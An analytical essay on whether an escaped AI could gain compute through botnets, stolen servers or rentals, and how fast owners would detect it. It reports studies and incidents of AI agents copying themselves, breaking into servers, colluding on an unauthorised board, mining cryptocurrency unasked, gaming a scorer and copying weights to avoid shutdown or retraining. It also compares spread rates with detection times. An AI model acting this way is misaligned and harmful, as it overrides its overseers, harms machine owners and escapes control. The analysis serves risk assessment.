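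This suits a botnet much better. Gaming computers could run copies of a 27-billion-parameter model while a few captured or rented servers did the training. The AI could improve a small model this way, particularly in subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is less clear how far the model could improve before it needed to be larger.

### What a captured server adds

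AI servers would be the most useful machines for an intruder because their GPUs exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, tens of thousands of times as fast as a 50-megabit-per-second home upload. But there are far fewer AI servers than home computers, and their owners have more reason to protect them. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would fill about two million servers with eight H100s each.

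But an intruder would need only 1,250 such servers to match the computing power of the botnet of three million computers in which 1% have an RTX 4090. Each server could run a trillion-parameter model at full speed, so the intruder could run about as many copies as the botnet could across chains of computers, and each copy would write about 50 times as fast.

Stolen servers would also be better for training, even if they were in different countries. About 20 of them, with eight B200s each, could repeat Covenant-72B's training run in roughly 80 days. Companies may soon train far larger models across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10-gigawatt training run. Those sites would be enormous data centres connected by very fast links, and an intruder with a few servers in each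 of a thousand companies would have neither. Even with no losses, 1,250 eight-H100 servers would need more than three years to do 6 × 10²⁶ operations. A government or developer that took over one of the largest data centres intact could do the same number in just over three weeks.

| Machine | Copies of a 27-billion-parameter model | Copies of a trillion-parameter model | Training a successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
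| Router or webcam | None | None | No use |
| Home computer without a good graphics card | One, at under four tokens a second | Impractical | Little use |
| Home computer with an RTX 4090 | One, at up to 75 tokens a second | About 25 computers per copy, at around one token a second | Small models in weeks; a frontier model in years |
| Eight-H100 server | Dozens | One, at over 50 tokens a second | A mid-sized model in months, with a few dozen servers |
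| One of the largest AI data centres | Millions | Tens of thousands | A frontier model in weeks |

A botnet's usefulness would depend heavily on the size of the AI. If a model small enough for a gaming card could do good AI research, an escaped copy could run thousands more copies of itself on home computers. If the research needed a trillion-parameter model, the same computers could run about a thousand very slow copies, and a few hundred stolen servers would be more useful.

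## Tests and incidents of AI systems taking over machines

To run more copies of itself on stolen servers, an AI would have to break into the servers, copy its weights and supporting software onto them, and start the model. Researchers tested these steps separately before anyone tested them together. In 2026, AI systems also broke into real organisations' computers without being asked to.

### Copying onto a machine the AI can already use

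Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested whether AI systems could copy themselves, without requiring them to break into another machine. They gave each of 32 language models software to run commands on a computer, a combination usually called an agent. They chose models with public weights because a model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot set up an independent copy of itself.

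The researchers gave each agent the login details for a second machine and told it to set up a running copy of itself there. The agent had to work out the steps alone. They left some of the necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Both "machines" were isolated environments on one physical server with eight GPUs. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes. An attempt succeeded if the new copy ran on its own and answered a message.

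Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, one based on a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to be better at copying themselves. This is good evidence that by early 2025 fairly small models could install themselves on a suitable machine once someone had given them access to it.

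RepliBench, a set of tests released by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, covers more of the steps an AI would need to spread to outside machines, but scores them separately. Its 20 groups of tasks fall into four areas: obtaining resources such as money and compute, copying a model's weights off the system that stores them, installing a model on new hardware, and keeping access to that hardware. Some tasks require the AI to pass financial services' identity checks or buy compute from a cloud company.

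*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The score counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds on only 7% of individual attempts would score slightly above 50%.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute but struggled to install a model on new compute and keep it running there.

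The Institute thought these models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require the AI to complete several steps in a row undetected. An AI with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time, even if the real stages were as easy as the tests.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

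In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research published a test in which they told an AI agent to both break into a machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with its supporting software. They built simple web applications, each with one security flaw, and put them on machines with suitable GPUs. The agent had to find the flaw and decide how to move the files. A run succeeded when the new copy answered requests.

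The table gives the results for the first target. "Runs attempted" leaves out the runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Runs, including refusals | Runs attempted | Working copies | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
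| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

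These rates are rough because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 65% to 90%. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but the true rate for either could be from a little over 20% to nearly 50%.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. But the resulting rates overstate how often a model would produce a working copy when asked. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in only 15% of all 82. Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none against the second, and 78% at the third stage.

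The Claude models improved mostly at the steps that follow the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its runs and transferred the weights in 32, but only six copies worked. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got 29 copies working. The break-in was so easy for these models that the test could not show any improvement in their hacking.

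The Qwen models found breaking in harder than copying the weights. Qwen3.6-27B took control in 28 of its 48 runs and moved the weights in 27 of those. Air and colleagues say that runs that failed during copying had usually exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once or run out of time for the transfer. Better supporting software might fix both problems.

### Three machines in under three hours

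The same study tested whether a copy could make another copy. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single set of instructions. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the instructions. The new copy then did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth.

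Each target had a different flaw, and no one intervened after the start. The chain spread across the three further machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then stopped it, although the last copy could have continued.

This demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not that chains are reliable. If Qwen3.6-27B had a one-in-three chance at each machine, as it did on the first target, about 4% of three-machine chains would succeed without a second try. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the researchers started each stage from a copy that an agent had set up. That model succeeded in 9% of attempted runs at the second stage and 6% at the third.

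The chain also gained very little compute. The three captured machines had one AI chip each: two A100s and an H100. At the prices Air and colleagues quote, renting these chips would have cost about $4.50 to $8 an hour.

### What made the test easier than the real internet

The flaws were common types, but each target had only one, and it was easy to exploit. The targets had no firewall to filter web requests, no limit on how often the agent could try, and no system for detecting intruders. Each application also stored login details for the machine it ran on, which real web applications rarely do.

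The instructions also named the target, so the agents did not have to search for one, and the researchers had made sure that it had enough memory to run the model. Qwen3.6-27B needed one A100 GPU, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100s and about 119 gigabytes of storage for its weights. Most computers on the internet lack such hardware. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent could reach and break into.

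The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers and could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. An AI that did this on the real internet would gain a helper, probably a less capable one, but would not have copied itself. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to take its weights from Anthropic, and each copy might then need much more hardware than Qwen does.

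The 81% is therefore best read as an estimate of what a model as capable as Opus 4.6 could do against easy targets if its weights were already public or stolen. Even then, the model would have to move its own weights, which might be a larger file than Qwen's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real, defended company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a collection of break-in exercises, in an environment that was supposed to have no open access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

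OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and announced the connection on 21 July.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live service. They gained full control of at least one live server and administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and they downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having high-level access to several clusters.

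The agents also did some of their work on outside computers. They ran code in an environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it to pass requests and results to and from other services. They stored files in another person's account on a third service. According to OpenAI's account of the intrusion, they did not run copies of the model on any of these machines, and the models themselves kept running inside OpenAI's evaluation.

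OpenAI itself started all the agents involved, as part of an evaluation that launched tens of thousands, so their number is not evidence of self-replication. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorised. Over 50 of them had joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. The agents found the board and joined the others without having to obtain a machine to run on.

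The attack addresses one weakness of the Palisade test. Hugging Face was a working company whose systems nobody had designed to be easy targets, and the agents found flaws in them without help. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether agents could move a large model. The largest file they downloaded in OpenAI's account of the intrusion was 731 megabytes, and the weights that Opus 4.6 installed in the Palisade test were about 160 times as large.

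### Related incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents had taken smaller steps of the same kind before July. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run set up a small web program on Hugging Face's hosting service, using login tokens that other people had accidentally made public. The program used a tiny amount of outside compute and was not a copy of the AI.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious network activity the next day and traced it to the evaluation, but let it continue. They discovered the administrator access on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had made the service unavailable.

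On 19 July, agents in another evaluation gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment and used it to open new connections between that environment and the internet. These activities triggered the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The agents gained no outside compute, because the cluster was already part of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's account does not describe them using the cluster to run more copies of themselves.

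### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) gives the clearest report of an AI diverting AI chips to another use. The paper describes ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training with reinforcement learning. Early one morning, a firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a mistake in its own settings. It then checked its records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

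According to the paper, the agent used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. No one had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. Press reports that an agent diverted chips to mining therefore match the developers' own account. The developers do not say when the incident happened, how many chips the agent used or whether it earned anything. No independent group appears to have checked their account.

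The agent used compute that its developers had already provided for training, so it did not acquire any outside chips. It also did not set up more copies of itself. An AI could use money from mining to rent more chips, but the paper does not report that ROME tried to.

### Ability and inclination

The Palisade agents broke into machines because the researchers told them to, so the success rates measure the agents' ability and are very weak evidence of what they would do unasked. To study what models are inclined to do, researchers have mostly put them in situations that give them a reason to copy themselves.

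Pan and colleagues report that some of their agents copied themselves without explicit instructions. While working on an unrelated task, one agent found signs that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself to another machine so that it could continue. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a suitable cluster. Air and colleagues also cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. After being trained on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

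All of these experiments gave the model a motive and an easy opportunity. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own testing. These findings are compatible, because a model might copy itself when it has a strong reason to, yet show no sign of looking for chances to do so in ordinary work.

The Hugging Face attack is more worrying in one way, because the researchers had not tried to tempt the agents into attacking an outside company. Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible exercises, and they were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them.

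Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been trying to get answers from Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded a month later that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's explanation has better support because its investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, although they relied heavily on AI tools to analyse these records.

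The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in anyway. They expected the results to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

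This is good evidence that some AI agents will take over other people's machines when it seems useful for a goal they already have, though not that they wanted more compute. But an AI whose job is to improve AI would have an obvious use for more chips, so a similar willingness to break rules could matter more in that case. A person could also instruct an AI to spread, and its own inclinations would then matter only if they led it to refuse.

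### Growing to thousands of machines

No published test has shown growth close to what the argument for a sudden jump requires. The longest Palisade chain added three machines, all supplied by the researchers. Agents have broken into a defended company and, separately, have installed working models on easy targets, but in none of the tests or incidents described here did an agent install a working model on a defended company's machines.

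The missing evidence matters because the speed of spread depends heavily on how often attempts succeed. If each copy makes one attempt an hour to set up another and succeeds with probability *p*, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each hour, on average. With a one-in-three chance, as for Qwen3.6-27B on the first target, one copy would become a thousand in about 24 hours. With a 1% chance, this would take about 29 days, and with a 0.1% chance, more than nine months.

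The one-in-three figure depends on every copy always having a new, easy target with a suitable GPU, but such targets would run out. If the world had roughly two million eight-GPU servers, as it did at the end of 2025, and one in a thousand were easy to reach and break into, the spread would stop at about 2,000 servers, or 0.1% of the world's AI compute. An AI that had escaped onto two servers would have increased its compute a thousandfold, while OpenAI's would have grown by less than 1%. The real proportion of vulnerable servers could be much higher or lower, and it would rise if the AI became better at hacking as it spread, as in the hacking-threshold argument.

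A large group of copies would also have to work together, and the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence that they could. METR found that hundreds of agents divided up work, shared tools and reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. They also had conflicts and sometimes failed to coordinate. These agents had a common message board and reliable computers, whereas copies on stolen servers would have to maintain their own connections as machines went offline.

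Finally, the AI would have to keep the machines it took. A Palisade run counted as a success as soon as the new copy answered, so the test did not measure how long a copy would last. If each copy has a 1% chance each hour of making another, the number of copies will grow only if they survive for more than 100 hours on average.

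## How soon it would be noticed and stopped

An AI that spread onto other people's servers would have to keep each one long enough to copy itself again and do useful work. The owners have several ways to notice, because heavy computing costs money and leaves records. Past thefts of computing power give a rough idea of how long owners take to notice.

### What gives large compute use away

An unexpected bill is an obvious sign of stolen computing power. At late-November prices, a server with eight H100s rents for about $570 a day, so an intruder who ran one on a company's cloud account would add about $17,000 to its monthly bill. If a customer doesn't pay, the cloud company has its own reason to investigate. Cloud companies and banks also keep payment records, and a cloud company may check who a customer is before it approves a large order.

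Large-scale electricity use is hard to miss. An eight-H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand such servers can draw about as much as 8,000 American homes. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. Running one at full power all month would add about $55 to a household bill at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour.

Copying an AI also creates network traffic. A trillion-parameter model that fills 500 gigabytes takes more than an hour to send at one gigabit a second, and many companies watch for unusual transfers. Alibaba's team first learned of its ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining from a firewall alert.

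Finally, the machine may slow down. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) notes that cryptocurrency-mining malware can slow a computer enough for its user to notice, and that companies see higher electricity bills and faster wear on their hardware. The 500-gigabyte language model would also use most of the memory on an eight-H100 server, so any AI job the owner was running there would probably crash. This would happen often, since most AI chips are already in use.

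### How long thieves have kept computers

The best general figures come from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases.

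These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, so they are only a rough guide to stolen compute. Some criminals, such as ransomware gangs, announce themselves when they demand payment, which shortens the median. An AI would have no reason to announce itself, but it would use far more computing power than a spy who reads email. The figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions.

A 2021 fraud case shows that a thief can keep access to a fairly large amount of cloud computing for months. Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. The companies noticed questionable data usage and unpaid balances during the fraud and asked him about both, but they did not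 immediately act on these warning signs.

At November 2026 prices, $3.5 million would rent about 200 H100s for eight months. Parks used the computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, which is less than a third of what the computing should have cost him, so an AI that paid its bills could not have grown this way.

Mining malware on ordinary computers can also last a long time. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil analysed about 1.2 million malicious mining programs from 2007 to 2019 and grouped them into campaigns. Most campaigns ended when a cryptocurrency's mining algorithm changed and the criminals failed to update their software. This suggests that many owners of infected computers had still not removed the malware.

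The same study found that criminals on underground forums claimed botnets of fewer than 2,000 machines offered a good balance between income and staying in business. Forum posts are weak evidence of how long botnets last, but these criminals had money at stake and thought that growing a botnet made them easier to catch.

### Botnets before and after takedown

The largest botnets have nevertheless run for years. 911 S5 ran for eight years before its operator closed it in July 2022. He reopened it under another name in October 2023, and police dismantled it about seven months later. But 911 S5 used its victims' computers to relay other people's internet traffic, which took little processing power. A botnet that ran language models would make the computers hotter, noisier and slower, so it probably wouldn't last as long.

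A takedown may not be permanent. The operators of Emotet, a botnet that first appeared in 2014, gave other criminals access to infected computers. Police in several countries took over the botnet's servers in January 2021, but new Emotet infections appeared that November. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of download records from 2015 and 2016, followed other malware operations for a year after attempts to shut them down. Some moved their activity elsewhere, and some carried on despite the attempt.

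Discovery may also come too late to prevent much of the damage. *Tracking What Works* (2026) describes a method for finding campaigns that trick people into installing password-stealing malware. Campaigns that used fake software as bait gained an average of 43.5% of their infections after the method first identified them, and those that used games gained 29.9%. The researchers think quick takedowns could have prevented some of these later infections.

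Police usually stop a botnet by seizing the servers that send it instructions. This would work less well against a network in which every machine held a working copy of an AI, since each copy could continue without instructions. But the copies would still have to communicate to work together on research, so losing their shared servers could slow them considerably.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general law requiring cloud companies to check every customer's identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained certain large AI models. It appears never to have finalized the rule. Cloud companies must still obey sanctions and export controls, and many check customers for their own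 protection.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since January 2026, California has required developers of models above the same threshold to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

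The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A separate cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires cloud companies to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of learning of it.

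These laws would do little to reveal a theft. A thief would not notify the Commission, and the training thresholds do not limit how many copies of a finished model someone can run. The reporting rules are more useful for tracking large developers, which could use the most compute but already buy it openly.

### Whether anyone could shut down scattered copies

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) argued that AI safety researchers were paying too little attention to AIs that might copy themselves and adapt outside anyone's control. He thought the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

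In the discussion that followed, one participant thought such an AI would have trouble growing. It might be hard to stop it from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop it from paying for compute. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to detect and shut down.

Others doubted that governments could control small purchases, because keeping the AI from getting any compute would mean policing everyone who bought or rented a server with eight H100s. One participant had rented three such servers the week before without an identity check. Another pointed out that many chips were already in private hands around the world, and that governments have found it very difficult to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely.

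The two sides disagreed less about how much computing power rogue AIs could get. A participant who thought a complete shutdown would be difficult still expected the world to be able to shut them out of most of the GPU supply. He did not claim that they could get 5% of the world's GPUs or compete with a well-funded company, and he thought their position would get worse as governments and companies became more careful with new chips.

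An AI that escaped onto two servers could grow a thousandfold and stay well within this limit, but it would then have less than 1% of OpenAI's compute. The argument that small servers are hard to police is therefore a good reason to expect some copies to survive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to overtake the leading developers.

Later work at RAND, a US policy research institute, considered what a government could do if an AI had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looked at three extreme options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

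The first was to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, a windowless building with metal sides could reduce the field inside about tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack.

The second option was to shut down the internet. This would hinder copies of the AI that needed to communicate, but the internet has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and many organisations have private connections. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting everything in a reasonable time would be impossible. The third option was to release another AI to hunt the original one. Such an AI does not exist yet, and people might lose control of it too.

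Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread this far. But he assumes a very capable AI that can survive without people to maintain its machines, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks these would probably be better if the authorities knew which machines to target. They would know where to find most AI chips, since five American companies own most of them, but home computers would be much harder to deal with.

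*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many were similarly pessimistic, thinking an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. Participants also wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response, since an attack by China would require a very different one. The exercise began after the agents had spread, so it provides no evidence about how likely such a spread is.

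### Acquisition time against detection time

Whether an AI could keep what it acquired depends on how quickly it grew and how quickly people noticed and responded. In a simple model, an AI takes one server from each of several organisations. Each organisation has the same constant daily chance of noticing, independent of the others, and half would notice within 14 days. With ten organisations, someone is about ten times as likely to notice on any given day, so the median time until one of them notices falls to 1.4 days. The table also shows the result if each organisation is as slow to notice as the victims of espionage.

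| Organisations hacked | Median time to first alarm, if each has a 14-day median | If each has a 122-day median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 days | 122 days |
| 10 | 34 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 3.4 hours | 29 hours |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 2.9 hours |

In this model, taking more servers does not give the AI more computing power before the first alarm. One server for 14 days and a hundred servers for 3.4 hours both provide about 2,700 H100-hours, which would cost about $8,000 to rent. The total depends more on how owners respond to that alarm. If each owner removes the AI from its own server and tells nobody, the AI keeps running on the others, and a larger theft produces more in total. If the first owner's warning leads everyone to check, the larger theft may end almost as soon as it begins.

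Air and colleagues' chain of copies took about 54 minutes to spread to each new machine. If an AI could take an eight-H100 server that quickly and keep it for 14 days before being detected, detection would take more than 370 times as long as acquisition. But the AI would gain only eight chips, which would increase its compute by half if it already had two such servers.

**A large rental.** Suppose an AI, or someone working for it, rents 5,000 H100s for a month. This costs about $11 million and might take two weeks to arrange. The cloud company knows about the customer from the start, but would need a reason to stop the rental. If the customer doesn't pay, the debt passes Parks's total of $3.5 million after about ten days. If the customer pays and seems legitimate, the rental could continue for months.

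A month's rental provides more than 1,300 times as much computing as the small theft. If the chips spent the month training at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the EU's reporting threshold. But a cloud company that became suspicious could easily cut off all 5,000 chips at once. A developer that rents the chips openly does not have to worry about detection.

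In a mass compromise, an AI on one server tries to spread to 1,250 servers with eight H100s each. As before, each copy makes one attempt an hour, and each server belongs to a different organisation with a constant chance of noticing. The next table shows when the first alarm would come and how long responders would then have before the AI reached its target.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Median time for one organisation to notice | First alarm | Servers held by then | Time left |
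| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in three | 14 days | 16 hours | About 100 | 9 hours |
| One in three | 122 days | 23 hours | About 840 | 1.4 hours |
| 1% | 14 days | 6 days | About 4 | 24 days |
| 1% | 122 days | 14 days | About 30 | 16 days |

The one-in-three rate comes from deliberately easy targets, so the AI would probably spread much more slowly on the real internet than in the first two rows. Those rows do show how an AI could spread too fast for detection to help. An alarm nine hours before the AI reaches its target is useful only if responders can understand it, warn other owners and fix the flaw in that time. OpenAI took 12 days to discover that its agents had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. In 1988 the Morris worm, a small self-copying program, infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within 24 hours.

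If owners only cleaned up their own servers, they would hardly slow a fast spread. With a 14-day median, each server would last about 20 days on average, so the AI would lose about 0.2% of its servers an hour. It would keep growing as long as more than 0.2% of its attempts succeeded and it did not run out of targets. Stopping it would take a coordinated response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and recommends that governments share information about compute.

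But reaching 1,250 servers quickly would not immediately give the AI much computing power. In the fastest case, it would have used about 35,000 H100-hours in the 25 hours it took to reach that number. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could provide that much in 72 seconds. Training a frontier model on the 1,250 servers would take more than three years, so people would have plenty of time to respond even if the first alarm came late. Speed would make detection irrelevant only if the AI could use its first hours or days of extra compute to become much harder to remove, or if nobody could remove it even after years of trying.

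## How much faster self-improvement would go with more compute

An AI that took over other people's machines might keep them for only a few days, so it matters how much they would speed up its self-improvement in that time. In a 2008 essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman gave a simple equation for the speed of self-improvement. The equation separates the effect of more hardware from that of better software.

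### Shulman's equation

Let *s* be the research that has gone into the AI's design so far, in researcher-years. Let *h* be the project's hardware, and *e* the number of AI researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project has *h* × *e* researchers at work, so research accumulates at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Research improves the design, so *e* rises as *s* rises. Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run. He argued that growth would proceed by steady doublings only if *e* depended on *s* in a very specific way, and that ten times as much hardware would then cause an "immediate explosion".

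In the equation, ten times the hardware makes research accumulate ten times as fast at every value of *s*. The project goes through the same stages but spends a tenth as long on each, so if each doubling took longer than the last before, it still will. The equation therefore doesn't support the claim that more hardware would cause an explosion, if an explosion means growth that keeps getting faster.

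Suppose, for example, that *e* = √*s*, and that the project starts with *s* = 1. The solution is *e* = 1 + *ht*/2, which gives these times:

| Rise in *e* | Time with *h* = 1 | Time with *h* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 16 | 16 | 1.6 |

With either amount of hardware, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. After about 3.3 doublings, which take 1.8 time units, the larger project has slowed to its original pace of one doubling every 2 time units. By then its software is ten times as efficient as at the start, while the smaller project has not quite finished its first doubling. The extra hardware therefore gives a large and lasting lead, but only a short period of unusually fast progress.

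If *e* instead rises in proportion to *s*, doublings come at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes them ten times as frequent for good. A doubling that took two years would take about ten weeks. This may be what Shulman had in mind, and people outside the project could reasonably call it an explosion. If *e* = *s*², growth accelerates on any amount of hardware. In the equation, *s* becomes infinite after one time unit with *h* = 1 and after a tenth of a unit with *h* = 10. A real AI would hit some limit first, but the extra hardware would still only bring forward an explosion that would have happened without it.

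Yudkowsky thought steady doubling was unlikely because it needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns. But under a law that is nearly right, doubling can look steady for a long time. With *e* = *s*^0.9, the pace takes nine doublings to fall by half, and the boost from a tenfold increase in hardware takes about 30 doublings to wear off. Extra hardware therefore helps an AI whose self-improvement almost sustains itself much more than it helps the one in the table.

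### What the uranium comparison requires

Yudkowsky's uranium pile analogy suggests that more hardware could turn a process that dies out into one that grows, which it cannot do in Shulman's equation. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes the pile by a number *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For an AI, *k* can stand for the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. Above 1, the series keeps growing. A jump in hardware can start an explosion only if it moves *k* from below 1 to above 1.

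Adding hardware does not raise *k* in Shulman's equation, unlike adding uranium to a pile, which raises *k* because fewer neutrons escape. In the equation, *k* depends only on how steeply *e* rises with *s*, so when *e* grows as √*s*, *k* is 0.5 however many chips the project has.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. Its version of *k* is how much an improvement raises research productivity divided by how much harder it makes the next improvement. If an improvement raises productivity by 4% but makes the next one 5% harder, *k* is 0.8. More compute produces improvements faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster, so *k* doesn't change.

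The comparison works only if an AI loses something on a small amount of hardware that it would not lose on a large amount. One possibility is that people do most of the research. Suppose the AI does 10% of a project's work. Doubling its efficiency adds 10% to the total work done. With ten times the hardware and the same human staff, the AI would do 53% of a larger total, and doubling its efficiency would add 53%. If *k* would be 1.5 for a fully automated project, it is 0.15 at the start and 0.79 after the tenfold increase. *k* passes 1 when the AI does two-thirds of the work, which takes 18 times the original hardware.

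Shulman made a similar point in words: when the hardware base is small, each software improvement adds little to the project's total research power. This is the best reason to think that a jump in hardware could start an intelligence explosion. But the argument assumes an AI that can already do every kind of research task and lacks only the chips to do more of them. It also doesn't apply to an escaped AI working alone, which already does all of its own research.

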